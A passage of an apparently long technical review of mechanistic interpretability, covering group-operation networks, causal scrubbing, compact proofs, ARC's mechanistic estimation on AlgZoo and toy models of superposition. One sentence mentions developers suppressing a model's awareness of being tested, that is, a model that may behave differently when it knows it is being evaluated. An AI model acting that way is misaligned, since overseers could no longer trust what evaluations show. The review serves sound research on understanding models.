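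The earlier accounts lacked a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. For shuffles of five cards, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges them as its shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron built from these vectors has both properties that the earlier teams had seen. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that McCracken and colleagues go too far in treating the coset result as a refutation of the matrix account.

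The new account also explains why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, a result that had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues showed that the common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

The new account was still incomplete. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, a far stricter test than those the earlier teams had used. Among 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the pairs of vectors it requires. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, although the team accepts that the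 program it wrote for that explanation may set the guarantee too low.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Such interventions can show that an explanation is wrong, but they provide weaker evidence that it is right.

### What small size made possible

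These teams could correct each other because the networks were small. Stander and colleagues could train many copies of the disputed network, run them on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and compare each neuron with all 156 subgroups, the smaller groups within the full group that define its cosets. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could download another team's network and test it. Nobody can search the possible explanations of a large language model as thoroughly.

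This supports starting with small models, but it also shows that even they can take a long time to explain. Stander and colleagues had a small network, every possible input and a well-understood branch of mathematics, and they still found the project difficult. Researchers were still disputing how networks do modular addition nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues announced a full explanation.

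The mistakes are also relevant to research on large models. Chughtai and colleagues had a formula that explained most of the variance, ablations that had the expected effects, and matrices recovered from inside the network, yet their account still lacked part of the mechanism. Researchers often have less evidence for a circuit in a language model, and usually no second team is trying to explain the same circuit.

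## How to tell when an explanation is complete

Chughtai and colleagues' account of networks trained on group operations passed several tests but missed part of the mechanism. An explanation can fit every example a researcher tries and still be wrong about how the network works. Several conflicting explanations can also pass the same test on the same network.

### How many explanations fit one small network

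In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods give the same output for every input, so we can only tell which one a network uses by examining its internals.

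The team applied two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that can do the task alone and then interpret its parts. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate results. Suppose the algorithm computes P, "at least one input is 1", and Q, "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 when P is true and Q is false. It outputs 0 for the inputs 0 and 0, but if a researcher replaces P with its value for the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 1. If a set of neurons represents P, copying their activations from a run on 1 and 0 into a run on 0 and 0 should also change the network's output to 1. The team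 tried only two algorithms and found 159 sets of neurons that passed every test, with some matching each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one.

These counts are high partly because the task is easy. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a fragment of the network can easily get them all right whether or not the whole network relies on it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models are very different, but argue that anyone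 who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

It may not always matter which of two explanations of a network researchers choose. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The two explanations could be interchangeable in the same way if they agreed about everything anyone wanted to predict. But they might agree on the inputs researchers have tested and disagree on others, so researchers have looked for tests that are harder to pass.

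### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, introduced this test, which makes every swap of activations that an explanation permits, all at once.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation from one run should work equally well in the other. Since A should depend only on the first number, the other two numbers' contribution to A can also come from a different input. C's activation can come from any input.

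The algorithm applies these rules from the output back to the inputs, so a single run can combine activations from many examples, up to 51 in one of Redwood's tests. The score is the share of performance that remains, where 100 per cent is the original loss and 0 per cent is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. In the team's explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The explanation scored 88 per cent when it specified how the first two heads get their information, and 84 per cent when it did so for only the third. It scored 72 per cent when it specified all three, because a more detailed explanation allows more swaps and has more chances to fail.

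The result for induction heads was more surprising. The simple, familiar account, in which a head looks for a match to the current token alone, recovered just 35 per cent of performance in a two-layer model. The team raised this to 86 per cent by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens and adding other routes for information.

A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector for one from a detector for the other. It can also overlook a mechanism that suppresses another. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb, and a second mechanism suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always works, the second mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that omits it can score too high. Redwood Research proposed letting an adversary add details to an explanation to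 expose such omissions.

A middling score is also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one author wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the numbers meant. A score of 72 per cent might mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some minor factors, or that it is too incomplete to be useful. A reader found that the explanation of how networks perform modular addition scored quite well on a test of this kind, yet researchers later disputed how those networks work.

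Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, suspects this is partly because it makes explanations look unimpressive, which he thinks they are. Its results helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research. Even the sparse circuits that Gao described in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* have passed only a weaker test, in which researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages.

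### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can't overstate a network's performance in this way, because it has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers performance as much as possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers have about 8,300 parameters each and an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent.

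The single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. Given 10, 12, 40 and 7, it puts almost all its attention on 40.

Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy, and the researchers measure its length by the computation it requires. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences gives its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding of the network. Anyone can prove instantly that the accuracy is at least zero. An explanation is useful if it helps prove a high minimum accuracy with little computation.

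| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately, then check a much smaller set of sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to avoid most of those checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

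The guarantees fall because the explanation treats attention as depending only on a number's size, which is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fit this description more closely tended to give higher guarantees. The parts of the proof that the team couldn't shorten generally corresponded to parts of the network it didn't understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading explanations from any source on both accuracy and simplicity.

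Small errors are the main obstacle. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together, and Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each one separately. The resulting errors had little combined effect in the real network, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. This made the total error orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee useless. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Deeper networks would give them more layers to build up in.

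A low guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. This matters for Wu and colleagues' results on group networks, where a similar method guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. A high guarantee is more informative, but it covers only the inputs and performance measure that the researchers specified.

### Estimates deduced from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs. Its 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, but with a different kind of mathematical explanation. ARC now looks for good estimates instead of guarantees. When making an estimate, researchers can treat small errors as unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise, instead of having to assume the worst case.

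A mechanistic estimate of a network's performance is one deduced from its parameters. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. A rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs someone tries. A person relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would change only for those 100 inputs and stay at 0 for the rest until someone found a structural reason to change it. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only on the inputs its developers are likely to try, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

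ARC judges estimates in two ways. The more practical way is to compare their error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is p, testing it on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3 per cent, 10,000 inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the conjecture to every method of estimation, if the estimator can use a record of the network's training. If that is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play.

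ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, tests for full understanding by counting surprise in bits. The result of a coin toss carries 1 bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance carries 11, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. The total includes every surprising fact the explanation relies on and any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Training makes a network unusual only to that degree, so a full explanation shouldn't have to rely on more coincidence. The count depends on a partly arbitrary choice of which outcomes to treat as equally likely beforehand.

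### The ten-parameter network

The networks ARC has studied most in *AlgZoo* read a list one number at a time. After each number x, a network updates its hidden neurons h:

new h = ReLU(Ah + Bx)

The model ends by computing Ch, which gives a score for each position in the list. The highest score should mark the position of the second-largest number. A, B and C contain the model's parameters, of which there are ten when the list has two numbers and the model has two hidden neurons. In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

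ARC built a version by hand that never makes a mistake and is easier to follow than the trained one. If the list is 3, 5, its two neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. In general, the first neuron computes the second number minus the first, the other neuron computes the first number minus the second, and ReLU sets whichever result is negative to zero. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the other, which is 2 here, and the score for the second position is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, where the 3 is.

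The trained network is a slightly distorted version of this. If the two numbers are x₀ and x₁, the difference between its scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where both coefficients are positive and their values differ across six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network fails there only when the two numbers are almost the same.

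ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, so if each pair is plotted as a point on a plane, every direction from the centre is equally likely. The error rate is then the fraction of a full circle that lies between the network's dividing line and the correct one. That fraction is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

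The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients are equal to within 1 part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions | 22 |

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It is therefore fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network. But the method is close to brute force, since it checks the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, and for a much longer list the checks would take more bits than the weights contain.

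### Where the explanation runs out

The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters. It takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the first. ARC also used what it learned to build a version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

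The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. Together, two neurons approximately track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Three more neurons compare the latest number with different maximums. After the numbers 3, 8 and 5, they hold approximately:

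- 3, which is the largest of all the numbers, 8, minus the latest, 5.
- 0, which is the largest number when the network leaves out the 8, minus the latest.
- 3, which is the largest number when it leaves out the 3, minus the latest.

Leaving out the 8 changes the result, so 8 is the largest number. The largest remaining number is the second-largest in the list. A network with one such neuron for every position could do the whole task this way, as ARC's hand-built network with 22 neurons does.

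ARC's analysis of the trained network stops in three places:

- The five neurons it has explained have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected.
- It can't match most of the trained network's neurons with those of the hand-built one. The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, which may not be the trained network's way.
- Its descriptions of the neurons are approximate. ARC hasn't worked out how the errors affect the network's accuracy, and they get larger for the more complex neurons.

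ARC can therefore describe part of what the network does but can't deduce from its weights that it will be right 95.3 per cent of the time. Many published explanations of language model circuits would probably fail the same test, since researchers rarely try to deduce a model's performance from them.

### Attempts on the challenge since January 2026

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling at estimating this network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, though it expects full understanding to be even harder.

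Two readers of the post made some progress. One closely matched the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but called this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. The other, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network. In Keane's account, the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the list, and its angle indicates a position. The network uses a smaller adjustment to distinguish whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

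Another participant asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing these patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activations. Keane replied with a more detailed analysis, in which many of the network's steps combine into a single linear operation once you know which neurons are active. Keane wasn't sure of having "exactly followed the brief", and neither reader reported an estimate that matched sampling. Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet.

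The software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* includes code for scoring explanations of *AlgZoo* networks, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar challenges on other small networks.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a way to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. The method starts from the known input distribution and calculates the averages, variances and more complex correlations of the activations, one layer at a time. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. In practice it often takes longer to run, because ARC hasn't optimised the code. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends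 the approach to several mathematical problems involving random quantities.

Those random networks have about 330,000 weights, more than 750 times as many as the 432-parameter network ARC can't explain, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to estimate. Unlike them, the smaller network is trained and recurrent. In a random network, only the simplest correlations matter much. Training can make particular complex ones important, and the method would need extra information about which to track. ARC also expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they use the same weights at every step.

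In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves identifying a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher adds that continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

### Whether safety work needs such a strict standard

Sampling already shows that the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, so it is unclear what anyone gains by deducing this from the weights. Developers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without meeting any such standard for explanations. Shlegeris thinks very faithful explanations are infeasible for anything but toy models, and researchers studying a model's internals should measure their performance on practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that conflicting explanations may be acceptable if they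 are useful for prediction or control.

ARC replies that sampling fails for rare events, including the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. A catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. If they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

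ARC's results on random networks give this some support. Its method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much computation as N samples require. Sampling is essentially useless for events that rare. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, presents matching sampling as a possible definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied directly to practical value. ARC also doesn't need a unique explanation, since any that gives a good enough estimate will do.

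This is a good answer for claims that a model will almost never do something, but most current safety work involves more modest claims. A team that wants to suppress a known behaviour can check whether the behaviour stops, and an incomplete explanation may be enough for that.

Meeting ARC's standard wouldn't be enough to rule out a catastrophe. Researchers would still need to define a catastrophe precisely and know what inputs the model will receive, and ARC has spent little time on either problem. A finished network might also be impossible to explain from its weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be done to a neural network. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording the network's structure as it forms during training.

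## The toy model of superposition and what it predicts

Researchers study modular addition and ARC's networks mainly to see how fully they can explain a small model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues instead built small networks to work out what large ones might look like inside. No other toy model has influenced the field as much.

### Why neurons respond to unrelated things

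Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain the difference.

A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so a later layer can separate them perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition.

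Rotation is a less convincing explanation in layers with ReLU, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues used superposition to explain why many neurons still respond to several features. An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m.

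### The set-up

The team tested whether a network would use those extra directions by training one to compress n invented features into only m dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance, I, which sets the weight of its reconstruction error.

In a single formula, the network's reconstruction of the features x is

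x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of these directions, so it shows how much of one feature leaks into the output for another. This leakage is called interference. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, because interference from an extra feature always increases the loss more than storing that feature reduces it. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always active. As the features become rarer, it starts to store more of them than it has dimensions.

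### Why interference is cheap when features are rare

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important, and each is active (equal to 1) with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both outputs are correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel out and the network misses both.

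If two features are each active independently with probability p, both are active at once with probability p², so the expected error from sharing a dimension is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing the dimension and 0.05 for dropping a feature. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

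The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher using a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the network barely stored these features.

In larger networks, the cases that matter most for very sparse features are those with exactly one active feature. If that feature has the value 1, the loss splits into two parts:

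Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Storing more features lowers the first part of the loss but raises the second if their directions overlap. Negative overlaps don't add to the loss, because the ReLU sets the negative values they produce to zero. A negative bias can also cancel the effect of small positive overlaps.

### Five features in two dimensions

The team's best-known example has five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important features at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores four as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon.

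In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, each feature therefore has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31 with two of the others and cos 144° = −0.81 with the remaining two. When the first feature has the value 1, the five outputs before the bias and ReLU are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

The ReLU removes the two large negative numbers, leaving two small errors. The squared overlaps of every feature with every other add up to 7.5, which Shi and colleagues show is the lowest possible total for five unit vectors in a plane. The negative overlaps account for about 6.5 of this.

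The following comparison assumes that all features are equally important and that there is no bias. It sums the squared errors over the five cases in which a single feature is active with the value 1.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 3 |
| Two pairs of opposites | 4 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.95 |

The pentagon is only slightly better, but a negative bias improves it. If the directions are about 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, the model outputs exactly 1 for a feature with the value 1 and 0 for its neighbours. But it outputs only 0.28 for a feature with the value 0.5. As a compromise, the trained networks have a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

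The pentagon appears only when features are rare enough, because it reconstructs inputs poorly when several features are active at once. For example, if two features 144 degrees apart both have the value 1, a network with no bias recovers each as 0.19 and gives the absent feature between them a value of 0.62. Two or more of the five features are active on 26 per cent of inputs at 80 per cent sparsity, compared with 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity.

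### Abrupt switches and regular shapes

The change from dropping a feature to storing it can be sudden. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and how important the second was compared with the first. Each network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or stored it alone in place of the first.

The simplified calculation with features of 0 or 1 shows why such a switch happens. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it gives a loss of Ip and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². When I is 0.1, sharing gives the lower loss once p falls below about 0.09. At that point the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

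The boundaries aren't always this sharp. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without a bias and found that some of the best solutions change smoothly. He also found a state the team had missed, in which the network stores both features in the same direction and confuses them. Redwood Research reproduced the original diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial superposition, where the network still drops some features, from full superposition, where it stores them all.

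With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the team found more regular shapes. To identify them, it measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps with the other four features add up to 1.5, so each feature gets 1 ÷ 2.5, or two fifths of a dimension. The measured values clustered at a few fractions:

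| Shape | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 2/3 |
| Pair of opposites | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 3/8 |

A large network divides its space into parts at right angles to each other, so features in different parts don't interfere. The features within each part form one of these shapes. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other would arrange themselves on a sphere. The pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" to the team, who thought at least part of it was probably peculiar to the toy model.

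The shapes can survive some unevenness in how often features occur. When the team made one of five features rarer, the pentagon bent, leaving that feature less room. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of features, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions and the rare feature dropped.

### Storing features and computing with them

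So far, the network has only stored features and read them back. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that this doesn't show how a network could compute with features while they are compressed. Real networks have to do this because each layer builds new features from old ones.

In their one test of computation, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so the network could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons between them. Each neuron processed one feature when the features were common, but many when each feature was active only once in a thousand inputs.

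In one case, the team could trace how two features shared a neuron. The neuron's input and output weights are 2 and ½ for feature A, and −½ and 2 for feature B. If B is −1, B's output is correctly 1 and A's output receives an error of ¼. If A is 1, A's output is correct but B's receives an error of 4. A second neuron pushes B's output far below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

The team couldn't measure how much extra computation superposition allowed, because they had induced superposition by making the features rarer. This also changed the task, so the losses weren't comparable.

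Later theory applies a stricter test: whether a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The standard problem is to compute AND for every pair of features, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 features. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives the example of a vision model that might detect a car by computing "wheels at the bottom" AND "windows at the top". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a single layer that computes many more of these ANDs than it has neurons, provided few features are active at once.

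Small networks can also learn this task through training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a solution in which each neuron draws on many features, using weights of only two sizes. A network whose first layer kept its random starting weights worked in a similar way, which suggests that almost any sufficiently mixed set of neurons would work. According to the paper, weights this tidy are unlikely outside toy models.

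*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a network computing N features in superposition needs at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons and N log N parameters. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 neurons but 20 million parameters. Superposition can therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons, but it can't reduce the number of parameters below roughly the number of features. Apollo Research's construction is consistent with this result, since the number of small networks it can fit into a large one depends on their total parameters and not on their neurons.

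A network needs much less capacity to store features than to compute them. If few features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to represent N of them grows only with log N. We can therefore infer little about how many features a network could compute in a layer from evidence that it stores a million there.

### A disputed example of computation

These constructions show what networks could do, but not whether training leads them to do it. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to offer a clear example. It had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. The obvious solution without superposition is to compute 50 of them perfectly and ignore the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.083 per feature, but the trained network achieved a lower loss.

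Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an accident of the design, a finding they first posted in June 2025. The original network also had a connection that carried the inputs around the neurons to the output. On the way, it placed the 100 features in random directions that overlapped slightly, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had a second job, which was to correct the leaks. In effect, their target was

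y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the corrections.

Several experiments suggested that the network's advantage came from M. On sparse inputs, networks trained without M did no better than the obvious solution. Making M larger increased the advantage, up to a point. When the team took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, the advantage disappeared immediately. The neurons also worked mostly in the 50 directions that mattered most in M. The team couldn't fully explain the network, and a solution built from M alone didn't match the trained network's loss, so the "probably" in the title is justified.

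A year later, one of the team found a way to make the example work. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the extra connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of their square. Suppose, for example, that a network can make either an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the other 50, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The first option has the lower total squared error (50 against 64), but the second has the lower total when errors are raised to the fourth power (about 41 against 50).

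The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. By the network's own measure, the obvious solution had a loss about 28 times as high. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve of these sets. When the researchers tested this account by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. They also replaced the network's weights with a simplified version that kept the sets but had only three adjustable numbers, and the loss rose by just 13 per cent.

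Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but here this depended on the loss function. With the usual squared error and no extra connection, the same network still computed half the functions and left out the rest. Language models train on a third kind of loss, so neither result shows whether they compute in superposition.

### What the model assumes

The 2022 model's predictions about real networks depend on how closely their features resemble the invented ones.

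| Assumption | Prediction that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Features are rarely active | Networks store more features than they have dimensions, and rarer features share more |
| Features are active independently of each other | Overlap is mostly harmful, so features spread out into pairs, pentagons and similar shapes |
| Each feature is a single direction, and the directions simply add up | A complete list of directions would describe everything a layer stores |
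| Features differ in importance, and the network gains by recovering each one | The most important features get dimensions of their own, and the least important disappear |

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Elhage and colleagues tested features that always occur together and found that networks store them at right angles if there is room, or side by side if there isn't. When there is very little room, the network merges them into one. Features that never occur together tend to be stored in opposite directions.

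Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, went further by taking the features from real text. They trained the same kind of network to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. Interference could help in this setting because some words often appear together. For example, when part of "December" leaks into the output for "Christmas", it usually makes that output more accurate. The network grouped words by topic and arranged the months in a circle, as researchers have also found in language models. The groups were clearest when the network had few dimensions to represent the words or when weight decay kept the weights small.

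This result is consistent with superposition but removes the reason to expect regular shapes. It also means that overlap between two directions may reflect a real relationship between the features, which a researcher would miss by treating all overlap as noise.

The assumption that each feature is a single direction also has exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite studies which found that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along a curve. Sparse autoencoders rely on much the same single-direction assumption.

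Elhage and colleagues drew bolder predictions from the model. Because superposition appears and disappears abruptly, they suggested that it might be possible to train networks without it, though these would probably perform much worse. They also expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some groups of neurons on each token. In the toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were reluctant to say how much of this vulnerability superposition causes in real networks. A later note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), extends the idea of interference from activations to the weights that connect features.

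Elhage and colleagues could check all of this in the toy model because they had chosen its features. Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so they compared the model's predictions with earlier observations of neurons in real networks. In InceptionV1, for example, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, which the model predicts if those layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. The researchers expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the shapes.

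Polysemantic neurons are fairly weak support for the toy model, because the team built it to explain them and they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Some neurons still ended up representing several features, because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for each of those features and training never separated them.

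## Whether large models really store features in superposition

The toy model suggested a way to study real networks. If a network packs many features into overlapping directions, a tool that finds those directions should make the network readable even when its individual neurons seem impossible to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere adapted an existing method, the sparse autoencoder, to do this, and much of the field adopted it. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons were far more readable than researchers had believed, and one of the people who introduced superposition to the field said they had misread their own examples.

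### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has one hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the layer under study. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it approximates a layer's activations x as

x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

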